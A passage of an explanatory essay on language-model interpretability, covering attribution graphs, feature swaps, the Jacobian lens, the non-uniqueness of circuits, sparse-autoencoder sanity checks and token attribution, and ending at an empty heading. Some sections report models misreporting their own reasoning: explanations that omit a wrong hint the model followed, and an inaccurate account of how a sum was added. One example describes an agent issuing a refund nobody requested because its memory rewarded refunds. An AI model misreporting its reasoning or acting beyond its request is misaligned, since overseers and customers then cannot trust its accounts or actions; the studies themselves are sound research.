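where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the slope of t's total input with respect to that activation, with everything non-linear in between held fixed. This is input times gradient, applied to an inner feature instead of a token. For edges that start at a token, the only change is that F can now be the total input of a feature in the third layer as well as a logit. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. So the scores are complete at every node, and nobody has to choose a baseline.

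An invented graph for the Dallas sentence shows how token scores relate to such a diagram. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 from the token "Dallas" and 1 from "state". The logit of "Austin" receives 3 from the "Texas" feature, 1 directly from "Dallas", and 2 from a feature that promotes names of capitals and gets all its input from "capital". The "Texas" feature thus supplies half of what reaches "Austin", and four fifths of that half comes from "Dallas". Adding up the paths gives each token its share:

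- "Dallas": ½ × ⅘ + ⅙ = 0.57
- "capital": ⅓ = 0.33
- "state": ½ × ⅕ = 0.10

These token scores are reasonable, but they would fit a network without a "Texas" feature equally well. If "Dallas" sent 3.4 directly to "Austin" and "state" sent 0.6, the shares would be the same. The graph separates the 0.40 that goes through "Texas" from the 0.17 that does not.

Anthropic's researchers compute such shares for whole graphs, ignoring the signs of the edges. If the matrix A holds the shares for single edges, the influence along paths of every length is

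A + A² + A³ + …

which multiplies matrices much as attention rollout does, but with inner features among the rows and columns. They use the result to decide what to leave out. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. A graph may then still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand and draw a much smaller diagram of the groups.

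The edges are slopes in a substitute model, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress features in that model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have worked with Anthropic on replicating and extending the method.

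### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The real graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has the same general shape as the invented one. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then promote "Austin". A more direct route also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through Texas. The model therefore reached the answer both in two steps and by simply associating the words.

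The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features that promote capitals almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but left the "Texas" features almost unchanged. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

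They then ran the model on the sentence about Oakland and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that were not US states required a stronger intervention.

Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt also produces "Sacramento", but this would happen whether the model first identifies the state or associates the city directly with the capital. In the feature swap, the prompt still contains "Dallas", so any direct association still favours "Austin". The answer changed because the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the state, which is good evidence that the model uses that representation.

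The Dallas sentence is a success the researchers chose to present. They judge that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### A rhyme that shapes the line before it

In the Dallas case, a reader could at least guess the missing step from the words. The same researchers also studied a prediction that depends on a word the model has not yet written. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

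The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line without considering the rhyme and then look for a suitable word at the end, which is possible in principle because a language model produces one token at a time.

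These features also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model chose a different transition that suited "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, usually after changing the rest of the line to lead up to it. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about the path of a lone white rabbit.

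When the model predicts "like", an input attribution method can score "carrot", "grab", "it" and the other tokens so far, but not "rabbit", which is not yet in the text. The line break might score highly, but its embedding is the same in every poem, so the score would not show what the model had computed there. Token scores also would not have shown that changing the "rabbit" and "habit" features affected the couplet's last word only when the researchers made the change at the line break.

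The researchers call this planning. The evidence supports a fairly modest reading of the word, namely that the model represents a possible ending in advance and that this representation influences the words leading up to it. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model had no planned word in the others or their transcoder failed to detect one.

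### What the weights contribute

"Texas" and "rabbit" are each an intermediate result for a single prompt. An explanation may also need facts that the network learned in training and uses in many prompts. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the connection between France and Paris, which is stored in the network's weights.

Ferrando and colleagues describe one place where it could be. Following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, they treat a feed-forward block as a memory with keys and values. Each unit u has a key kᵤ, which it compares with the running sum x, and a value vᵤ, which it adds to the running sum in proportion to the match:

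output = Σ nᵤ vᵤ, with nᵤ = g(x · kᵤ)

Here g is the block's non-linear function. Suppose one unit's key matches a running sum that contains both "France" and "capital", so that its activation nᵤ is 5, and its value raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.8 times nᵤ. The unit then adds 4 to that logit. If "France" is missing, the key does not match, so leave-one-out gives "France" a score of 4.

If a researcher replaces the value with one that promotes "Lyon" by the same amount, the model gives a wrong answer, and "France" scores 4 for that answer too. The heat maps are identical, although the error lies entirely in the changed value. Real networks spread a fact over many units and layers, so we shouldn't expect to find a single unit for Paris, but spreading the fact out would not make the token scores more informative.

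*Circuit Tracing* examines how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path in the graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general, including football. Another starts at Jordan's name and activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". This second path depends on something the model learned about Jordan. Suppressing the basketball features had a large effect on the answer, with the prompt unchanged.

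The weights can also contribute a method of calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit. The second group includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to complete the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995.

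The reference contains neither 1959 nor any request for addition. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A heat map could show that "36" and "Polymer" mattered, but a reader who did not already know when the journal started could not work out the year from that.

Asking the model is also an unreliable way to learn these steps. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the sum instead contained the two parallel groups of features.

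### Putting activations into words

Building an attribution graph requires a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, and a lot of labelling by hand. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies the running sum at a middle layer by the model's final matrix, skipping the remaining layers. It works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the network represents information differently.

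Activation verbalisers use a language model to describe activations. Barez and colleagues cover two, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes copies an activation into a run on a new prompt, designed so that the model's continuation describes the activation. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations it receives. For example, one could give this model an activation from the end of the Dallas sentence and ask which state it concerns.

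The answer "Texas" would be evidence of what someone can read from the activation, but it would not show that the original model used this information to reach "Austin". The verbaliser could also have recognised only "Dallas" and supplied the state itself. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a particular kind of information, also don't show whether the model uses what they detect. To test that, researchers again have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

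Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combine a readout in words with such tests. Their Jacobian lens measures how an activation in a middle layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. For layer l, they compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

where hₗ,t is the running sum after layer l at position t, and h_final,t′ is the running sum after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts. To read an activation h, they treat Jₗ as a replacement for all the remaining layers:

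lens(h) = softmax(norm(Jₗ h) × W)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and W is its final matrix. The result is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Jacobian Scopes uses similar slopes but measures them from the input embeddings of one text. Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to try to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to write from how the model uses it in one prompt.

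For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returns "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reach the top of the lens's list in that order, followed by the answer, 49.

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in the lens, so researchers can measure how much "spider" and how much "ant" an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8. The same method changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light", which also changed the word before it, so "coming fight" became "morning light".

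Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new step in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures roughly indicate how often a result like the one for Texas and California holds outside a chosen example, although the method is different.

The direction for "spider" could contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly rather than through the animal. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, "8" and "6", and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The animal swap worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

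They also tested whether the lens finds the part of an activation that matters. They built a second representation of each intermediate step, without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same step in different words. They then split this representation into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part usually accounted for 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. The table gives the results of swapping each part on 90 questions.

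| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part that the lens reproduces | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

The small part that the lens can translate into words had most of the effect on the answer. When the rest changed the answer, it was mostly because later layers turned it back into something the lens could translate.

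Gurnee and colleagues also tested the link between France and Paris by swapping the directions for "France" and "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. So the activation carries the country, and the weights of the later layers supply the fact the prompt asks for. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers in the form that the lens detects.

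Gurnee and colleagues call the readable part of the activations a global workspace, after a theory in neuroscience about information that becomes available to many processes in the brain at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part with the thoughts a person can describe and reason with, as opposed to the unnoticed processing that controls posture or breathing. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences. The comparison suggests that much of the computation should not depend on the readable part at all, which can be tested.

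In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but the model's answer depended on it only when naming an author, so finding a word in the lens is not enough to show that the prediction relied on it.

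The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On mathematical word problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text, as tokens that an input attribution method can score.

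## How reliable explanations from inside the model are

A complete record of a language model's computation explains very little about how the model reached its output. Anyone with the weights can record every multiplication and addition of the forward pass, and the record proves that the tokens of the Dallas sentence lead to "Austin". But if a model has two billion weights and uses each of them once at each of the sentence's 11 positions, it performs 22 billion multiplications. Reading one per second would take about 700 years, and the reader still wouldn't know whether the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

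Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr to neural networks: the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the implementation of that algorithm. We know a network's implementation exactly, but we want to know its algorithm. An explanation, on their account, compresses the network's calculations into something that a person can understand and apply to new cases. Compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is also compressed but a person can't understand it.

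Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate stages also match the activations in the corresponding layers. Two networks that compute the larger of a and b by different steps are only behaviourally faithful to each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a single ideal explanation, stated in terms of the structures it has learned. They acknowledge that they are only conjecturing that people could understand this explanation. It is also unclear whether experiments could identify it.

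### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For each possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

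They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its units to logic gates. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0 if both are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. The unit computes OR if we count activations of 1 and 2 as true, but AND if we count only 2 as true. The other units rule out some of these labels, but the circuits still had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, roughly 45,500 in total.

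Starting from an algorithm did not produce a unique answer either. An algorithm can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and searched the network for activations that could represent their intermediate values. To test each candidate, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

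The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last four layers, which contained ten units in all.

XOR is an easy test for a candidate circuit to pass, because apart from a little noise it has only four possible inputs. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which should rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained one network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. They accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to justify that. In their experiments,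 choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

One response is to claim only what the candidate explanations have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs and models. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though the components carrying it out differed. In another study they cite, separately trained sparse autoencoders differed in their individual features but matched in the larger subspaces those features occupied. This suggests that "the model identifies the state first" may be a safer claim than "these twelve features identify the state".

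### When the rest of the network reacts

Removing a component changes the input to later components, so the measured effect includes changes in their output. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for missing attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Austin". If a researcher removes it and later heads add 2 more than before, the logit falls by only 1.

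The fall of 1 correctly measures what happens without the head, but it understates what the head did in the original run. The researcher can hold the later heads at their original values and measure a fall of 3, but this puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself. The later heads may not have started compensating until the researcher intervened, whereas "superb" is already in a review before someone deletes "great".

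An intervention can also exaggerate a component's role. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could work without the silenced one. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To show what it does, researchers should say in advance which other quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone. The suppression tests on the Dallas sentence partly meet this standard, because the researchers also measured which other features stayed almost the same.

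### Patches that open an unused route

A patch can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that plays no role in normal operation. Méloux and colleagues mention this criticism, which Makelov and colleagues made in 2023 and called an interpretability illusion. A small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers:

Dallas: (1, 0) and Oakland: (−1, 0)

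The first number depends on the city, but the later layers don't use it. The second number would make the model more likely to answer "Austin" if it were positive, but it is 0 for every city. The model gets its information about the city through some other component.

Now suppose a researcher patches only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). In the Oakland run, replacing this part with its value from the Dallas run adds (1, 1) to the activation:

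(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the later layers favour "Austin". The diagonal direction combines the first number, which tracks the city but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output but doesn't depend on the city. The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction represents the city and that the model uses it. Patching the whole activation would expose the mistake, since it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and has no effect on the answer.

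The risk is greatest when a program searches for the direction with the largest effect. Wu and colleagues defended such a search method by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation. That seems right for someone who wants to steer a model, but the direction in the example would still falsely explain how the model produced "Sacramento" for Oakland.

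Hu and colleagues note that patching results can also depend on how the researcher alters the prompt and which measure of the output they use.

### Readable features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders capture only part of what they approximate. In the main comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), fully trained autoencoders explained 85% of the variance in the activations. The other 15% may be noise or may contain something the model needs. Attribution graphs represent the unexplained part as error terms, which nobody can interpret. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, says that newer designs have brought no progress in understanding this error and that it may be impossible to eliminate. A graph in which much of the influence passes through error terms therefore explains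 little, even if its edges add up exactly.

The part that autoencoders do capture can also be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of these models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features per autoencoder, basing each description on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

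For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Results fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word received a new random embedding, so the test was still measuring something. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may supply the structure. Every occurrence of "Texas" normally starts with the same embedding, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even in a random network that has learned nothing.

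Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "Texas" is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, while one that responds to "Dallas" and other references to the state is better evidence.

Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at or above 0.8. A third version fixed the random weights that largely determine which activations trigger a feature. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones, using summary figures from their paper.

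| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features that detect a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing targeted facts through the features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, since interventions are supposed to provide stronger evidence than readable descriptions. But the "random" versions were not entirely random, because each still trained the rest of the autoencoder. A cosine limit of 0.8 also leaves a lot of freedom, since a direction within that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, where these activations have 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results show that these four measures cannot distinguish a good set of features from a much worse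 one, but they don't show that trained features are arbitrary.

A test with known features gives more direct evidence. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations by adding up random combinations of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. Some directions were common and others rare, as seems to be the case in language models. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, in each case mostly the common ones. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the design and the data, and the explained variance did not show which design had recovered the most directions.

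Neither study tested the cross-layer transcoders used to build Anthropic's attribution graphs. Still, their results mean that a readable label on a feature in such a graph is not enough evidence that the model uses the concept.

### How much attribution graphs cover

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, but they developed the method and "satisfying" is their own judgement. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that these examples are a biased sample. When a prompt has no good graph, the transcoder may have missed a mechanism, so researchers can't assume that the model handles the other three quarters of prompts in the same way.

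The graphs also take the original model's attention weights as given. They can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why a head attended to "Dallas", which is sometimes the interesting step.

Some of the experiments that support the graphs are less independent than they look. Anthropic's researchers usually hold activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer while they intervene. Before that layer, the direct effects on other features agree with the graph by construction, even if the model would normally behave differently. After it, the results can contradict the graph, either because other mechanisms are stronger or because an indirect path in the graph does not exist in the model. The researchers call the second problem mechanistic unfaithfulness. Changes in the model's output, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento", are a more demanding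 test, and the researchers consider them the most important check. They chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions.

### What would count as evidence

Palumbo and colleagues turn their demand for a step-by-step match into a formal standard. The explanation must be a program. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another translates symbols back into activations. The program then has to pass four checks:

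- Given the network's actual activations, a single step of the program produces the right symbols.
- The program still has the right symbols at that point if it has run by itself from the beginning.
- Replacing a single part of the network with the matching step leaves the final output unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to that point with the program also leaves the output unchanged.

All four checks need to hold only for a large share of inputs, which researchers can estimate from a test sample. The second and fourth checks are necessary because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for 4% of inputs, every step is within a 5% limit, but the whole program could be wrong for up to 40%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known analysis of a small transformer trained on modular addition included evidence similar to the single-step checks but not to the cumulative ones.

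This standard requires a program for the whole network, and Palumbo and colleagues applied it only to small transformers with a single task. It also does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues used essentially the first check, accepting an interpretation of a circuit only if its gates were consistent with the activations from one layer to the next, and hundreds of interpretations passed. Palumbo and colleagues call their axioms necessary but say they may not be sufficient.

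For partial claims about large models, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes comparing every result with a control that, as far as possible, lacks only the information in question. Its experiments concern models' explanations of their own answers. A multiple-choice question begins with a sentence saying that an expert chose a certain option, which is always wrong. In three models, this hint made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. The experiments test whether the hint still influenced the computation that produced the explanation.

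In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted which option the hint had named, with an R² of 0.95. Moving the activations along this direction changed the explanation's next-token probabilities more than moving them along comparable random directions did, in all three repetitions. Many studies would stop at this comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the labels, so they no longer matched the hints, and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on fitting the direction to the correct labels, which the comparison with random directions would not have revealed.

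Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the influence of the hint is "not established", because it could have acted through a pathway that the experiments did not test. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the result is hard to interpret because the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. The standard also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before seeing which location gives the best result. Otherwise, a search across thousands of features and dozens of layers will find an impressive result by chance.

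The Dallas experiment compares well with this standard in one respect, because a general disturbance might stop the model from answering "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". The inserted "California" features might still promote "Sacramento" through a route that the model doesn't normally rely on. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of layers addresses a related worry. Swapping the animal worked in earlier layers than swapping the number of legs.

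### Faults shared with token scores

Many of these problems have counterparts in input attribution.

| Problem | Token scores | Internal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of comparison | Zeros, a mask or another text as the baseline | The second prompt or control used for patching |
| Unnatural states | Texts with gaps, or blends of embeddings | Combinations of activations that no text produces |
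| Redundancy | Another word does the same job | Later components make up for a missing one |
| Several answers | Methods divide the credit differently | Different circuits fit the same behaviour |
| Weak tests | Some heat maps barely change with random weights | Features of random networks look readable |

Disagreements between attribution methods and disagreements between circuits are not equally serious. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently, but both are correct about the function's outputs, so no further experiment on the function can show that one of them is wrong. Two circuit explanations can conflict about what happens inside the network, and an experiment may be able to rule one out. The 159 matches in the XOR network suggest that the usual experiments may not be enough.

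Internal explanations also depend on choices that token scores don't require. Everyone who uses the model works with the same tokens, but inner features depend on how someone trained an autoencoder, and the descriptions of these features can be false. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, features that never activate and features that change between training runs among the known failures. An attribution graph adds a substitute model and manual grouping, each with its own errors. Leave-one-out uses no autoencoder, feature descriptions, substitute model or grouping, so if deleting "Dallas" lowers the logit by 3, that drop is a fact about the model regardless of how people interpret it.

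Researchers can test a claim about an intermediate step, such as "Texas," and correct it if it is wrong. Token scores leave out these steps, and measuring the scores better would not add them.

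## Which explanation serves which purpose

Someone who only wants to know which paragraph of a contract an answer came from doesn't need an explanation of the model's intermediate steps. Molnar, who has written a textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues on behalf of such users in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* (2026). In his view, research on the internals of language models has delivered little so far, especially for the people who use them. Shapley values and LIME can be applied directly to a language model, because it is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Ye and colleagues also have a practical aim, which is to find out which examples in a prompt helped the model work out the task.

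Barez and colleagues consider token scores insufficient on their own for explaining a model's internal computation. They also criticize their own field, where many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, an assumption they call largely untested. The usefulness of both token scores and mechanistic explanations therefore has to be checked for each task.

### Finding the text behind an answer

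The model predicts its answer one token at a time, so each input token gets a score for each output token. An eight-token question with a six-token answer produces 48 scores, which is more than most users want. Molnar suggests grouping the tokens of a sentence or paragraph and removing them together, which should also require less computation. He estimates that Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred model runs.

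Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score whole steps in the work of an agent, a language model that carries out a task using tools and stored memories. In their example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel, and the agent issues a refund nobody requested because its memory contains past refunds that earned high ratings. To find the responsible step, they replay the history and record how much each new step raises the log-probability of the action:

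gain of step i = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If the probability of a refund is 0.01 after the customer's message and 0.6 after the memory, the memory's gain is log(0.6 / 0.01), or about 4.1. Within the steps that have the largest gains, Qian and colleagues then score each sentence. They add the fall in log-probability when they remove the sentence to the difference between the log-probability with that sentence alone and with the full text. The term for the full text cancels out, which leaves

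score of sentence s = log P(action | s alone) − log P(action | everything except s)

The researchers tried this on eight histories they had constructed for Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a finance assistant with a strong preference for frugality recommends a $1,000 chair. The step with the largest gain was the user's report that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had saved money and brought in extra income. The result is sensible, but the researchers had built such an influence into the case.

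The gains depend on the order of the steps. If two memories contain praise for refunds, the first may raise the probability of a refund and the second add almost nothing, even though deleting only the first might not prevent the refund. This dependence on order is easier to defend for an agent's history than for the words of a sentence, because the agent received the steps in that order.

Both methods need the model's probabilities, which the owners of closed models often withhold. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use only text. They collect prompts and responses from a model and train a separate network to give matching pairs a low number, called energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. Another network learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the response by minimising

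E(selected sentences, response) − E(other sentences, response) + λ × (size of selection)

where E is the energy and λ sets the penalty for selecting many sentences. After training, the user no longer needs to query the original model. But the scores reflect which sentences tend to go with which responses, and Rezaee and colleagues themselves call their method observational, not causal. A sentence could score highly because it shares a topic with the answer, even if removing it would change nothing. They chose the mismatched pairs to discourage this.

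### When the model writes out its reasoning

An agent's history also includes its own thoughts, which Qian and colleagues score like any other step. The same applies to any model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, since each reasoning token becomes input for later tokens.

Suppose the memory of past refunds raises the probability of a refund only from 0.01 to 0.02. The agent then writes the thought "A refund would please this customer", which raises the probability to 0.9. The thought has a gain of about 3.8 and the memory only 0.7. These scores correctly identify the thought as what made the refund likely, but they don't explain why the agent wrote it. One could explain the thought by computing how each earlier step affected its probability. This fails when the cause is in the weights, as with the default rule in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

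The scores for the words in the original question also depend on how the reasoning is treated. Molnar's procedure changes the question but keeps the answer tokens that the model has already written. If the model has written a long chain of reasoning, this measures only a word's direct influence on the answer. A word that mattered because it prompted the reasoning could score zero, since the reasoning stays in place after the word is removed. Removing the word and letting the model reason again from the start captures the whole effect, but this requires many complete responses because they vary from run to run.

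Long reasoning is hard to explain from a network's internals too. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single output token, and Barez and colleagues say it is still difficult to summarise computations that unfold over many tokens.

### Asking the model what it relied on

It would be much easier if the model could tell the user which information it had used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response by naming the information it had relied on, or by writing "none".

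To test whether the suggestion had mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed it and ran the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the reruns. They counted the suggestion as non-influential if the model had not originally followed it, or if the model still gave the suggested answer in three or four reruns. They left out cases where the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two reruns.

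Nine of the eleven models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it made no difference. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 55% and 23%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of case, so random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, the highest of the eleven models.

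Training a model to report the influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answer. After such training, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the statement that users see. Zhou and colleagues got better results by training the final statement directly, with the results of the removal test as labels, which raised the same model's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The model still omitted 14% of the influential suggestions and credited 14% of the non-influential ones, and it barely improved for information in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

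The removal test is a form of leave-one-out, so even a perfect statement would give the user only information that they could get from a few extra runs, though it would save them from doing those runs. A suggestion can also reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" does not rule out such internal reliance.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for signs that a report is accurate. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. Then they asked the model to state these preferences as numbers. Early in training, the model already chose well, but the correlation between its stated preferences and its actual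 choices was only 0.25. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although the training never included such reports.

They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one model in each pair from the early stage and the other from the late stage. In each model, they measured how much each newly trained part mattered for choosing and for reporting. The two sets of scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Token scores could not show whether the same parts of the network produce the choice and the report. However, all the accurate reporters came from the late stage and all the inaccurate ones from the early stage, so some other difference between the stages may explain part of the result.

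### A cue that nobody suspects

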